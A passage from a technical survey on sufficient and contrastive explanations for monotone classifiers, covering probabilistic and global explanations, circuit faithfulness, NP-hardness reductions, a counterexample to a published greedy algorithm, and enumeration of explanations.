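Pr[κ(z) = κ(v)] ≥ δ,

where z agrees with v on S and takes random values elsewhere. The features here are yes/no, and each free feature is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Setting δ = 1 gives exact sufficiency.

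The weaker guarantee can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear classifier with 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is present, a sufficient set must contain the first feature and 250 others. But fixing only the first keeps the prediction positive with probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 are present in a random completion and only 250 are needed.

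That classifier is monotone, since it has no negative weights. However, a monotone model does not make the probabilistic test monotone. Take the monotone function f = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ and the input (1, 1, 0), for which the output is positive. The probability of a positive output depends on the fixed features as follows:

| Features fixed at their values in (1, 1, 0) | Probability of a positive output |
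|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| x₁ | 3/4 |
| x₂ | 3/4 |
| x₃ | 1/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

With nothing fixed, five of the eight inputs are positive: the four with x₃ = 1, and (1, 1, 0) itself. Fixing x₃ = 0 excludes the four with x₃ = 1 and leaves four inputs, of which only (1, 1, 0) is positive, so the probability of a positive output drops from 5/8 to 1/4.

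This drop can make the deletion algorithm return a set that is not minimal. Suppose δ = 5/8 and the algorithm tests the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. Freeing x₁ lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps x₁, and it keeps x₂ for the same reason. It then frees x₃ and returns {x₁, x₂}. But x₁ alone gives 3/4, and even the empty set gives 5/8, so {x₁, x₂} is not minimal. A second pass fixes this by dropping both features.

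Repeated passes can still miss a smaller sufficient set when the model is not monotone. Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature example equivalent to a classifier that outputs 1 unless exactly two features are present. For the input (1, 1, 1), the probability that the output stays 1 is 1/2 if any two features are fixed and 5/8 if none are. If δ = 5/8, the algorithm cannot remove any single feature, although it could remove all three together. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses the term "locally minimal" for sets from which no single feature can be removed, whether or not they contain a smaller sufficient set.

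Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for every decision tree and every δ. The probability for any one set is easy to compute for a tree, but the search is hard because showing that no single feature can be removed no longer rules out a smaller δ-sufficient subset.

### How monotone models make single removals work again

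Arenas and colleagues proved that, for monotone models with yes/no features, if a δ-sufficient set is not minimal, we can remove some single feature from it and still have a δ-sufficient set. Checking single removals is therefore enough to tell whether a δ-sufficient set is minimal.

Suppose the prediction is positive. If the set contains a feature whose value is 0, we can free that feature, because letting it rise to 1 can only make a positive output more likely. Otherwise every fixed feature has value 1. The probability with a feature free is the average of the probabilities with that feature at 1 and at 0. By monotonicity, the first is at least as large as the second, so fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability. The test is therefore monotone on these features, and single removals are enough, as they are for exact sufficiency. The argument for negative predictions is the same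 with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Their algorithm removes one feature at a time and starts again after each removal, until no single removal is possible. The proof also suggests a shortcut for positive predictions: we can first free every feature with the value 0, which leaves the probability at 1. The test is monotone from then on, so one pass through the remaining features is enough. In the example, we free x₃ first, and a single pass then reaches the empty set.

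Each test requires the exact number of completions with a positive output, so the theorem applies only to monotone models for which this number can be computed in polynomial time. These include monotone decision trees and monotone free binary decision diagrams. But counting is #P-complete even for perceptrons, so the theorem does not cover non-negative-weight networks in general. The corner test does not help, because it shows whether all completions have the same prediction but not how many have a positive output.

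Sampling is a practical alternative. By a standard bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. That is far more than the two evaluations of a corner test, but it is feasible for a fast model. However, the estimate cannot reliably show whether the true probability reaches δ when the two are very close. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the threshold at random from a narrow interval around δ, so that it is unlikely to be too close to any probability the algorithm must compare with it. The algorithm then finds a smallest set for the chosen threshold, with a small, adjustable chance of failure. As they observe, a bank customer who asks for a 95% explanation is unlikely to mind one that holds for 94.9997% of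 similar applicants.

The proof for monotone models also depends on the features being independent. Suppose a model outputs x₂, and x₁ = 1 usually occurs with x₂ = 0. The model is monotone, but fixing x₁ = 1 makes a positive output less likely. Arenas and colleagues leave correlated features to future work.

### Explanations averaged over many inputs

A test can also be monotone in the set of fixed features when the model is not monotone and the guarantee is only probabilistic. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, assign each set of features a value and look for small sets whose value is at least δ. The local value is the probability above, for one input. The global value is the average of the local values over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the random completions. They prove that adding a feature to the set never lowers the global value, for any model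 and any distribution.

For the function f = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃, fixing x₃ raises the global value but lowers the local value for (1, 1, 0). With nothing fixed, the global value is the probability that two random inputs have the same output, which is (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 17/32. Fixing x₃ means that the second input must share the first input's value of x₃. If that value is 1, both outputs are 1 and always agree. If it is 0, the outputs agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. The global value with x₃ fixed is the average of these two cases, 13/16.

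For yes/no features and two classes, Bassan and colleagues derive the exact gain from fixing one more feature. For each setting of the features already fixed, it is

2p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)²,

where p is the probability that the new feature is 1, and g₁ and g₀ are the probabilities of a positive output when it is 1 and when it is 0. The gain averages these amounts over the settings, so it cannot be negative. In the example, p = 1/2, g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 1/4, which gives 9/32, the difference between 17/32 and 13/16.

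Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal global explanation. If the distribution is a finite dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and tree ensembles. The global value depends only on the model's predictions for the rows of the dataset, so one evaluation per row is enough. For the same models and datasets, finding a subset-minimal local explanation remains intractable unless P = NP.

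If the features are also independent, the global value is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much when more of the others are already fixed. In the example, fixing x₁ adds 1/32 when nothing else is fixed, 1/16 when x₃ is fixed, and 1/8 when x₂ and x₃ are both fixed. Bassan and colleagues also define a global value for contrastive explanations, which is the average probability that the prediction changes when the features in the set vary and the others stay fixed. When the features are independent, that value is submodular, so a feature adds less as the set grows.

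These properties let us approximate the smallest global explanation by starting from the empty set and repeatedly adding the feature that raises the value most. For contrastive explanations, the result is larger than the smallest by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows. The bound for sufficient sets has an additional term that depends on how strongly the features interact. Both bounds assume a finite dataset with independent features, a combination that real data rarely satisfies exactly.

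Unlike a local explanation, a global one identifies features that determine the model's predictions on average, so a set with a global value of 0.95 may still fail to explain why the bank rejected a particular applicant. The global value can also be uninformative when a finite dataset is used as the distribution. If every applicant in the data has a different income, fixing the income leaves only one matching row, so income alone has a global value of 1 whether or not the model uses it. That value doesn't show whether income determines the predictions for new applicants.

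### Circuits inside a neural network

The same distinction matters when the explanation is made of parts of the model instead of input features. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, a circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by patching the components outside it, which means replacing their activations with fixed values, such as zero, or with activations from other inputs. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close enough to the full network's.

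Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a faithfulness condition monotone if a faithful circuit remains faithful when it gains components, and many conditions are not monotone. One of their examples is a network with three hidden units that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x. The network subtracts the second from the first and adds the third, so its output is x. Suppose a circuit is faithful if it gives exactly this output for all x between 0 and 1 when the removed units are set to zero. Removing any one unit changes the output to 0 or 2x, so a search that deletes one unit at a time stops with the whole network. Yet the third unit alone is faithful, because the contributions of the other two cancel.

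Hadad and colleagues prove that a faithfulness condition is monotone if it meets three requirements:

- The circuit must stay close to the full network for every input in a continuous region.
- It must do so for every patch that the outside components can produce on inputs from a second region, which contains the first.
- Combining activations from different inputs in the second region must always give a pattern that some single input in that region can produce.

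When a component joins the circuit, its activation comes from the actual input instead of a patch. Under these requirements, that activation was already an allowed patch, so the smaller circuit has passed the same test.

The third requirement is hard to meet because all the components respond to the same input. The two ReLU units in the example always have equal activations. Taking one activation from x = 0 and the other from x = 1 gives the pair (0, 1), which no single input produces.

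If the condition is monotone, one pass of deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit, with one check per component. Otherwise, repeated passes guarantee only a locally minimal circuit, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. Monotonicity also gives a hitting-set duality like the one for features. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful, and the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some experiments, deletion found circuits that matched this bound, so they were as small as possible.

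A monotone condition limits the number of checks, but each check can still be slow. Hadad and colleagues ran their checks with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs over a continuous region of inputs. One experiment compared certified circuits with circuits tested only on sampled inputs. It set activations outside the circuit to zero, so it did not use the monotone condition, but it shows how long such checks take. For a network with 31 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, finding a certified circuit took 612 seconds on average, or about 20 seconds per neuron, while finding a sampled one took 0.3 seconds. The certified circuits had 15.8 neurons on average and were faithful throughout the region by construction. The sampled circuits were smaller, with 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19.2% of them were faithful throughout the region. For an image classifier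 with 72 convolutional filters, each certified circuit took almost 50 minutes to find.

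## Finding the smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm finds an explanation that cannot be shrunk, but a shorter one may exist, as it does for the student with 10 in everything. Finding a smallest explanation is hard even for simple monotone networks. A published algorithm is claimed to find one quickly for most networks with non-negative weights, but the claim fails on an example with four features.

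### Hardness by way of set cover

El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove the hardness with a reduction from set cover. This is the problem of deciding whether at most K sets from a given list are enough to include every element. For example, suppose a city has four districts and five possible sites for fire stations:

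| Site | Districts it can serve |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 4 |

Sites A and B together serve the whole city. So do C, D and E, and removing any one of those three would leave part of the city unserved. With five sites we can find the smallest group by trying every combination, but the general problem, set cover, is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it.

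The reduction turns the list into a network with one yes/no input per site and one hidden unit per district. A site's input has weight 1 in the units of the districts it serves and weight 0 in the others. The activations are step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold. A hidden unit outputs 1 if its sum is above 0, meaning at least one chosen site serves its district. The output unit adds up the hidden units and outputs 1 if the total equals the number of districts, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the chosen sites serve the whole city. The network is monotone because it has no negative weights and its step functions never decrease.

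For abductive explanations, take the input in which every site is chosen, which gives output 1. A set of sites is sufficient if the output stays 1 when all other sites are set to 0, which happens exactly when the set serves every district. The smallest abductive explanation is therefore the smallest cover, {A, B}. The deletion algorithm can miss it. If it tests A first, it drops A because C and D serve the same districts. It then drops B because the remaining sites serve B's districts too, and returns {C, D, E}.

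For contrastive explanations, we start with the input in which no site is chosen and the output is 0. Switching on some sites changes the output exactly when those sites serve every district, so the smallest contrastive explanation is also the smallest cover. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smallest explanation of either kind in every monotone network would solve set cover in polynomial time.

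### What monotonicity still gains

Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an unrestricted network, partly because checking a proposed set is itself hard. For a monotone network, the corner test checks a proposed set with two evaluations, so the set is a certificate and the problem is in NP. The set-cover reduction shows that the problem is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete.

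A solver with access to the model's internals can handle an NP problem in one call, but a Σ₂ᵖ problem generally needs many calls because checking each candidate set is itself a hard problem.

The contrastive problem is NP-complete for monotone networks, as it is for unrestricted ones. Monotonicity only removes the search for new feature values, since it is enough to try moving the chosen features all the way up or all the way down.

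Finding an explanation close to the smallest is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that, for unrestricted ReLU networks, approximating the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if the result may be almost √n times the minimum size, where n is the number of features. Their proof does not apply to monotone networks, but the set-cover reduction turns a cover with K sets into an explanation with K features and vice versa, so approximating the smallest explanation of a monotone network is at least as hard as approximating the smallest cover.

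### A greedy algorithm that claims to be exact

El Harzli and colleagues point out that their hardness proof uses step functions, which are discontinuous, whereas most networks in use have continuous activations. For those they propose a greedy algorithm. To find an abductive explanation of a positive prediction for an input v, it works as follows:

1. Start from the lowest possible input. For each feature, set that feature alone to its value in v and record the model's output.
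2. Sort the features by these outputs, from highest to lowest.
3. Start from the lowest input again and set the features to their values in v in the sorted order, keeping each change, until the prediction becomes positive. Return the features changed so far.

The result is always a sufficient set, because the last evaluation is at the low corner for that set. For a contrastive explanation of a negative prediction, the algorithm starts from v instead and raises features to their maximum values until the prediction changes. The other two cases are symmetric. With n features, each run takes about 2n evaluations.

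We can try the algorithm on the student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0), with an A as the positive class. With every other mark at zero, the exam mark gives a score of 6, the quiz 3, the homework 0.5 and the research project 0. The algorithm fixes the exam first and then the quiz, which brings the score to 9, and returns {quiz, exam}, the right answer.

El Harzli and colleagues claim that the result is always a smallest explanation if the network has non-negative weights and its activations are non-decreasing, continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. The ReLU and the sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1) both qualify.

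Their proof depends on a lemma about how fast the output f changes with each feature. According to the lemma,

∂f/∂xᵢ = Bᵢ · G(x),

where Bᵢ is a constant for feature i, and G(x) is the same for all features. If this were true, the ranking of the features by their effect would never depend on the values of the other features, so a ranking made at the start would remain correct throughout.

The lemma is true for a single unit. If f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), then the derivative for feature i is wᵢ times the slope of σ, and the slope is the same for all features. The proof then extends this to deeper networks by induction. With one hidden layer and no activation on the output, the derivative is

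∂f/∂xᵢ = a₁w₁ᵢs₁ + a₂w₂ᵢs₂ + … ,

where aⱼ is the weight of hidden unit j in the output, wⱼᵢ is the weight of feature i in unit j, and sⱼ is the slope of the activation in unit j. Here the constant for feature i is different in each term, because each hidden unit has its own weights. The proof nevertheless takes it out of the sum as if it were the same in every term. That is valid if all the hidden units weight the features in the same proportions, but hardly any trained network is like that.

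The lemma would also have an implausible consequence. If the derivatives always had the proportions B₁ : B₂ : … : Bₙ, the output would depend on the features only through the sum B₁x₁ + … + Bₙxₙ. One unit with a suitable activation could then compute anything the network could, however many layers the network had.

### A counterexample with four features

An error in a proof does not make the theorem false, but a small network does. Neither this counterexample nor the reduction from CLIQUE that follows is a published result, but readers can check both by hand. Let

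f(x) = 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄),

where each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the prediction is positive if f(x) is at least 5. No weight is negative, and the bias of −1 is allowed. The input is (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the output is 0 and the prediction negative. We want the fewest features whose change can make it positive.

Raising x₁ or x₂ alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, because the first unit needs both. Raising x₃ or x₄ alone gives 1. The greedy algorithm therefore ranks x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, and continues like this:

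| Features raised to 1 | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 1 | Negative |
| x₃, x₄ | 2 | Negative |
| x₃, x₄, x₁ | 2 | Negative |
| x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 12 | Positive |

The greedy algorithm returns all four features. But raising only x₁ and x₂ gives an output of 10, so {x₁, x₂} is enough. The greedy result is not even subset-minimal, since x₃ and x₄ can both be dropped.

The abductive version of the algorithm also fails on the same network. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 12 and the prediction is positive. The algorithm starts from the lowest input, makes the same evaluations as before, and again returns all four features. But the set {x₁, x₂} is sufficient, because the low corner (1, 1, 0, 0) has an output of 10.

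The algorithm makes the same mistake with a smooth network, so the corner in the ReLU is not the cause. If we replace the two units with the sigmoids σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30) and σ(20x₃ + 20x₄ − 10), the outputs stay close to 0 when x₁ or x₂ rises alone and close to 1 when x₃ or x₄ does. Raising x₁ and x₂ together still gives about 10.

The algorithm fails because it measures each feature's effect separately, and x₁ has no effect until x₂ has also risen. Such interactions are common in monotone tasks. For example, a lender might require both a steady income and a deposit, and give little weight to either alone.

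### Finding a smallest explanation remains NP-hard for ReLU networks

A better algorithm might still be exact for these networks, but a reduction from CLIQUE shows that it could not run in polynomial time unless P = NP. CLIQUE is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of people contains k who all know each other. We build a network with one feature xᵤ per person, ranging from 0 to 1, and one hidden unit

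ReLU(xᵤ + xᵥ − 1)

for each pair u and v who know each other. The output is the sum of the hidden units, and the prediction is positive if it is at least k(k − 1)/2.

When every feature is 0 or 1, a hidden unit outputs 1 if both of its people are chosen and 0 otherwise, so the output is the number of chosen pairs who know each other. A group of k people forms k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If we choose at most k people, the output therefore reaches the threshold only if we choose exactly k and they all know each other. Feature values between 0 and 1 do not help, because raising them to 1 never lowers the output.

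If the input is all zeros, changing at most k features can make the prediction positive exactly when the group contains k people who all know each other. Finding the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer, ReLU activations, and all weights equal to 1.

For abductive explanations, we start from the all-ones input. If fewer than k(k − 1)/2 pairs know each other, the answer to CLIQUE is no. Otherwise the prediction is positive, and a set S of people is sufficient if the low corner, with everyone outside S set to 0, still reaches the threshold. If S has at most k people, this happens only when S is k people who all know each other.

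The greedy algorithm's ranking is arbitrary in these networks because choosing one person alone never activates a hidden unit, so all the outputs in the first step are 0.

The fire-station network leads to the same conclusion. If there are d districts, we can replace the step in each hidden unit with the ramp min(1, max(0, z)) and the step in the output unit with min(1, max(0, z − d + 1)), where z is the unit's sum. Both ramps are continuous and meet the conditions of the claim. For yes/no inputs, every sum is a whole number, so the outputs are the same as before. An exact greedy algorithm would therefore solve set cover in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

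No correction appears to have been published. The conference version, *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), contains the same claim and no correction notice. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites it among work on monotone models without mentioning a problem. The hardness results for step activations are unaffected because they do not depend on the lemma.

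### The explanation sizes in the experiments

El Harzli and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on two datasets. Loan Defaulter has 28 features and concerns whether borrowers on an online loan marketplace repay. Blog Feedback has 276 features and concerns how much feedback a blog page will receive. They chose a threshold to turn the amount of feedback into a yes/no question. They kept the networks monotone by setting negative weights to zero after each training pass.

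For Loan Defaulter, the algorithm's contrastive explanations had 1.8 features on average and took 1.5 seconds each. Its abductive explanations had 27.6 features, nearly the whole input, and took 5 seconds. For Blog Feedback, every contrastive explanation had a single feature. The size of the abductive explanations depended on the threshold, and each took roughly 16 to 23 seconds.

Since the algorithm is not exact, these sizes are upper bounds on the smallest ones. The single-feature explanations for Blog Feedback are an exception. They are already as small as possible, because a prediction cannot change if no feature does. For the others, a little more computation could tighten the bounds on the smallest size. Running the deletion algorithm on a returned set would remove any superfluous features. Counting the features that can change the prediction on their own would give a lower bound, because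 each is a contrastive explanation by itself and so, by the hitting-set duality, belongs to every sufficient set. If 27 of the 28 loan features had this property, no sufficient set could have fewer than 27 features. The paper does not give this count, so it is unclear whether the abductive explanations were long because the models needed nearly every feature or because the algorithm added superfluous ones.

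### Explanations no longer than the worst case

A more modest aim is to find an explanation that is short compared with the longest one any input needs. Complexity theorists call a sufficient set a certificate. Each input has a smallest sufficient set, and the certificate complexity of a model f, written C(f), is the largest size of these sets across all inputs. If C(f) = 5, every prediction has an explanation with at most five features.

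*An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) shows that, for monotone models with two classes and yes/no features, every subset-minimal explanation has at most C(f) features. Suppose S is a subset-minimal abductive explanation of a positive prediction. S contains only features with the value 1, because freeing a feature with the value 0 does not change the low corner. Now take the input where the features in S are 1 and all others are 0. Its prediction is also positive, so by the definition of C(f), its smallest abductive explanation T has at most C(f) features. T also contains only features with the value 1, so it lies inside S. Fixing the features in T at 1 guarantees a positive prediction, so T is sufficient for the original input too. Since S is minimal, T must equal S, and S therefore has at most C(f) features. The argument for negative predictions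 is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged.

The deletion algorithm therefore already achieves this bound, whatever order it tests the features in. But the bound is weak when some inputs need far more features than the input we want to explain. For example, suppose a model with 1,000 yes/no features outputs 1 if x₁ is present or if all the other 999 are. When every feature is present, {x₁} is sufficient, but the deletion algorithm drops x₁ if it tests it first, and returns the other 999. This result is within the bound because an input with only x₁ missing needs 999 features.

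Several algorithms reach the bound with different numbers of evaluations. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) trace the deletion method for monotone functions, which takes n evaluations, to Angluin (1988), who modified an algorithm by Valiant. They prove that no algorithm can do much better if it starts at the given input and each new evaluation differs in only one feature from an earlier one, even when C(f) = 1. For example, if the output equals one unknown feature out of 1,000, finding that feature may take hundreds of evaluations when testing features one at a time, but only about 10 when switching off half the remaining candidates at each step.

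Blanc and colleagues then give a randomised algorithm whose number of evaluations grows as k⁸ log n, where k is a bound on C(f). It starts with no features and adds influential ones, instead of deleting features. The algorithm estimates the value of p at which positive and negative outputs are equally likely for a random input in which each feature is 1 with probability p. If this critical value is at least 1/2, the algorithm fixes the most influential feature at 0, and otherwise at 1. Each step moves the critical value further towards 1 or 0, until the output is constant. Repeating the process produces a sufficient set for the given input, with size polynomial in k, and deletion then reduces it to at most k features.

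Gupta and Manoj replace this with the binary search described earlier, which takes at most C(f) searches of about log₂ n evaluations each. This matches a lower bound by Blanc and colleagues up to a constant factor. For 1,000 features and explanations of at most five, the formulas give:

| Method | Growth in evaluations | With n = 1,000 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Angluin) | n | 1,000 |
| Blanc and colleagues | k⁸ log n | About 3.9 million, ignoring constants |
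| Gupta and Manoj | k(log₂ n + 1) | About 55 |

The algorithm with k⁸ log n evaluations would be worse than plain deletion here, and would become better only with millions of features. It was still a theoretical advance because it showed that the number of evaluations need not grow in proportion to n.

Blanc and colleagues also show that monotonicity is essential, because for arbitrary functions the number of evaluations must grow at least as fast as 2ᵏ. The same is true for monotone functions if the algorithm must use random inputs instead of choosing them.

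Gupta and Manoj extend their method to monotone models with numerical outputs, where an explanation must fix the exact output. They find one set of features that prevents the output from rising and another that prevents it from falling, and combine the two. The combined set has at most 2C(f) features, and finding it takes about twice as many evaluations.

### When the shortest explanation takes exponentially many evaluations

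Gupta and Manoj prove that finding a smallest explanation can be extremely hard. Their example uses a model with a hidden set P of k features. The model outputs 1 if more than k features are present and 0 if fewer are. If exactly k are present, it outputs 1 only if they are the features in P. The model is monotone, and when all n features are present, P is the only smallest explanation.

Only evaluations with exactly k features present are useful. Testing any such set other than P returns 0, which rules out only that set. To have at least an even chance of finding P, an algorithm must try about half of all the sets of size k. With n = 60 and k = 30, that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ evaluations, which would take nearly 1,900 years at a million per second. But any 31 features are sufficient, so 60 evaluations are enough for deletion to find an explanation with at most one more feature than the smallest.

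This lower bound does not depend on P ≠ NP, but it assumes that we see only the model's yes/no output. The hidden-set model is a perceptron. For k = 30, each feature in P can have a weight of 31/30 and every other feature a weight of 1, with a threshold of 31. The weights of the features in P add up to exactly 31, those of any other 30 features add up to less, and those of any 31 features reach the threshold. Anyone who can read the weights can find P by sorting them.

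### Where sorting is exact

Sorting works for a perceptron because the effect of changing a feature on the weighted sum does not depend on the other features. The ranking must use this sum, however, and not the output of an activation that can be flat. Take the single unit

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 5),

with all features at 0 and a threshold of 0.5. Raising any one feature leaves the output at 0, so the greedy algorithm of El Harzli and colleagues sees a four-way tie. If it happens to start with x₃ and x₄, it returns all four features, although x₁ and x₂ are enough. Their lemma is true for this network, so the failure comes from a second gap in the proof, which overlooks ties caused by flat activations. With a strictly increasing activation such as the sigmoid, sorting by the output of a single unit is exact.

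The same method works for additive models, which have the form

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each function fᵢ can have any shape, but depends on only one feature. Suppose the prediction is positive when f(x) is at least 0. For each feature, let the drop Δᵢ be the largest amount fᵢ can fall below its current value as the feature varies. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the drops of the features outside the set add up to at most f(x). To make the set as small as possible, we leave out the features with the smallest drops first.

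For example, suppose f(x) = 4 and the drops are 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1. We can free the last three features, whose drops add up to 4, so the smallest explanation is the first two. If the deletion algorithm tests the feature with the drop of 4 first, it frees that feature and then cannot free any other. It returns the remaining four features, which form a subset-minimal explanation twice as long as the smallest one.

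If the functions are monotone, computing each drop takes one evaluation, at the feature's lowest value. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case where each fᵢ is a small neural network that need not be monotone. The free features vary within a small region around the input, and a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, is used to estimate the drops. The algorithm needs only the order of the drops at first, so it narrows the bounds on each one until they no longer overlap. Each network has a single input, so the algorithm can narrow the bounds for all of them in parallel. A binary search through the sorted list then finds how many features can be free. The number of further verifier calls this takes grows only with the logarithm of n, while the deletion algorithm needs n calls and may return a longer explanation.

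Bassan and colleagues prove correctness with an exchange argument. Suppose a sufficient set contains feature i but not feature j, and j has the larger drop. Replacing i with j keeps the set sufficient, because the free features now have a smaller total drop. Repeated swaps turn any smallest explanation into one that contains the features with the largest drops.

### Interactions between features

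Additive models cannot represent interactions, such as a deposit that matters only for applicants with a steady income. Refaeli and colleagues study models that are sums of small components, each of which may depend on several features. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even when each component depends on at most a fixed number of features. For monotone models, the corner test keeps the problem in NP, but interactions between pairs of features are enough to make it NP-hard. The CLIQUE network is an example, since each of its hidden units depends on two features.

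Exact explanations are still feasible if the interactions are sparse. Refaeli and colleagues link any two features that share a component, and merge the components in each linked group. If all the groups are small, the features in different groups contribute separately, as in an additive model. Within a group, the drop depends on which combination of features is free, so sorting is no longer enough. Their algorithm instead uses a verifier to bound the drop for each combination, then chooses the free features with an integer program, an optimisation problem over whole-number variables.

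They compared the resulting smallest explanations with those of two deletion algorithms on nine datasets. One of the two tests the features in a fixed order and the other in an order based on how sensitive the model is to each feature. The table shows five of the datasets, with the average size of an explanation as a percentage of all features:

| Dataset | Smallest | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
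|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| California Housing | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 |
| German Credit | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 |

On the first two datasets, deletion was almost optimal with a good order. On the two credit datasets at the bottom, its explanations were about two to three times as long as necessary, though ordering by sensitivity did slightly better on German Credit. The models were not monotone and the free features could vary only near the input, so the gap may be different for monotone models whose free features can vary over their full range.

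Refaeli and colleagues also give a method for interactions that are not sparse. It treats each component as having its own copy of any shared features, so it can compute each drop separately. This is normally too cautious, because the copies may take contradictory values. For instance, one component might be lowest when a shared feature is 0 and another when it is 1.

When every component is monotone and the free features range independently over intervals, all the components reach their minimum at the same low corner. The copies therefore never conflict, and the cautious test is equivalent to ordinary sufficiency. Each drop then takes one evaluation of the component instead of a verifier call. A model with pairwise interactions needs only three drops per pair, one for each way of freeing one or both features. A single integer program then finds a smallest explanation of a positive prediction,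 and the same method works for negative predictions with the high corner. The program can still take exponential time in the worst case, as the CLIQUE reduction implies, but it needs no search over completions.

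## Listing all explanations, testing whether a feature matters, and Shapley values

A single explanation can mislead when many others exist. Suppose a bank opens an account for anyone who supplies at least one document from each of ten pairs: a passport or a driving licence, a payslip or a tax return, and so on. This rule is a monotone function of 20 yes/no features. For an applicant who supplies all 20 documents, every choice of one document per pair is an abductive explanation, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, and with 30 pairs there would be more than a billion. If the bank shows the applicant only one explanation, and it includes the passport, the applicant may think the passport was essential.

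The same decision has only ten contrastive explanations, because the applicant loses the account only by lacking both documents in some pair. Listing these pairs describes the decision completely. But both lists can be long. If a model with 20 features accepts whenever at least 10 are present, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 abductive explanations and 167,960 contrastive ones.

The monotone models that Marques-Silva and colleagues tested had far fewer abductive explanations per prediction, averaging 1.03 on the bankruptcy data and 5.64 on the diabetes data.

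### Deciding whether another explanation exists

When we know only a few abductive explanations, it is easy to look for another. A new one must leave out at least one feature from each known explanation. We therefore try every way of choosing one feature to free from each, and use the corner test to check whether the remaining features are sufficient. If they are, deletion reduces them to a new explanation. If no choice works, the list is complete. But each known explanation multiplies the number of choices by the number of features it contains, so 30 explanations with two features each give 2³⁰ choices.

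No method avoids this growth in general unless P = NP. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prediction of a monotone classifier with N features has more than N/2 abductive explanations. The problem is in NP because a list of just over N/2 explanations is a certificate, and corner tests can check each one.

The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a monotone classifier. Take the formula

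(a or b) and (not a or not b).

The classifier has two features for each variable. Here they are a, a′, b and b′, where a′ stands for "not a" and b′ for "not b". The classifier outputs 1 if both features of some variable are present, or if the rewritten formula, (a or b) and (a′ or b′), is true. Neither condition contains a negation, so the classifier is monotone.

When all N features are present in the input, the pairs {a, a′} and {b, b′} are abductive explanations, and in general there are N/2 such pairs. The proof sets aside formulas in which the same variable or negated variable appears in every clause, since they are trivially satisfiable. No other explanation can contain a whole pair, because it would not be minimal. Any other explanation must therefore make the rewritten formula true without using both a variable and its negation, which gives a satisfying assignment. In the example,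 {a, b′} corresponds to a being true and b false. An explanation beyond the N/2 pairs therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same construction proves the result for contrastive explanations, starting from the input with no features present.

### Listing explanations with a satisfiability solver

Marques-Silva and colleagues list the explanations by combining the two single-explanation algorithms with a satisfiability solver. Their method adapts MARCO, an algorithm by Liffiton and colleagues (2016) for analysing inconsistent sets of logical statements. It works as follows:

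1. Ask the solver to mark each feature as free or fixed, subject to the conditions collected so far. There are none at the start.
2. Run the corner test on this choice.
3. If the predictions are equal, the fixed features are sufficient. Reduce them to an abductive explanation by deletion, and add the condition that at least one of its features must be free.
4. If the predictions differ, the free features can change the prediction. Reduce them to a contrastive explanation, and add the condition that at least one of its features must be fixed.
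5. Repeat until no choice satisfies all the conditions.

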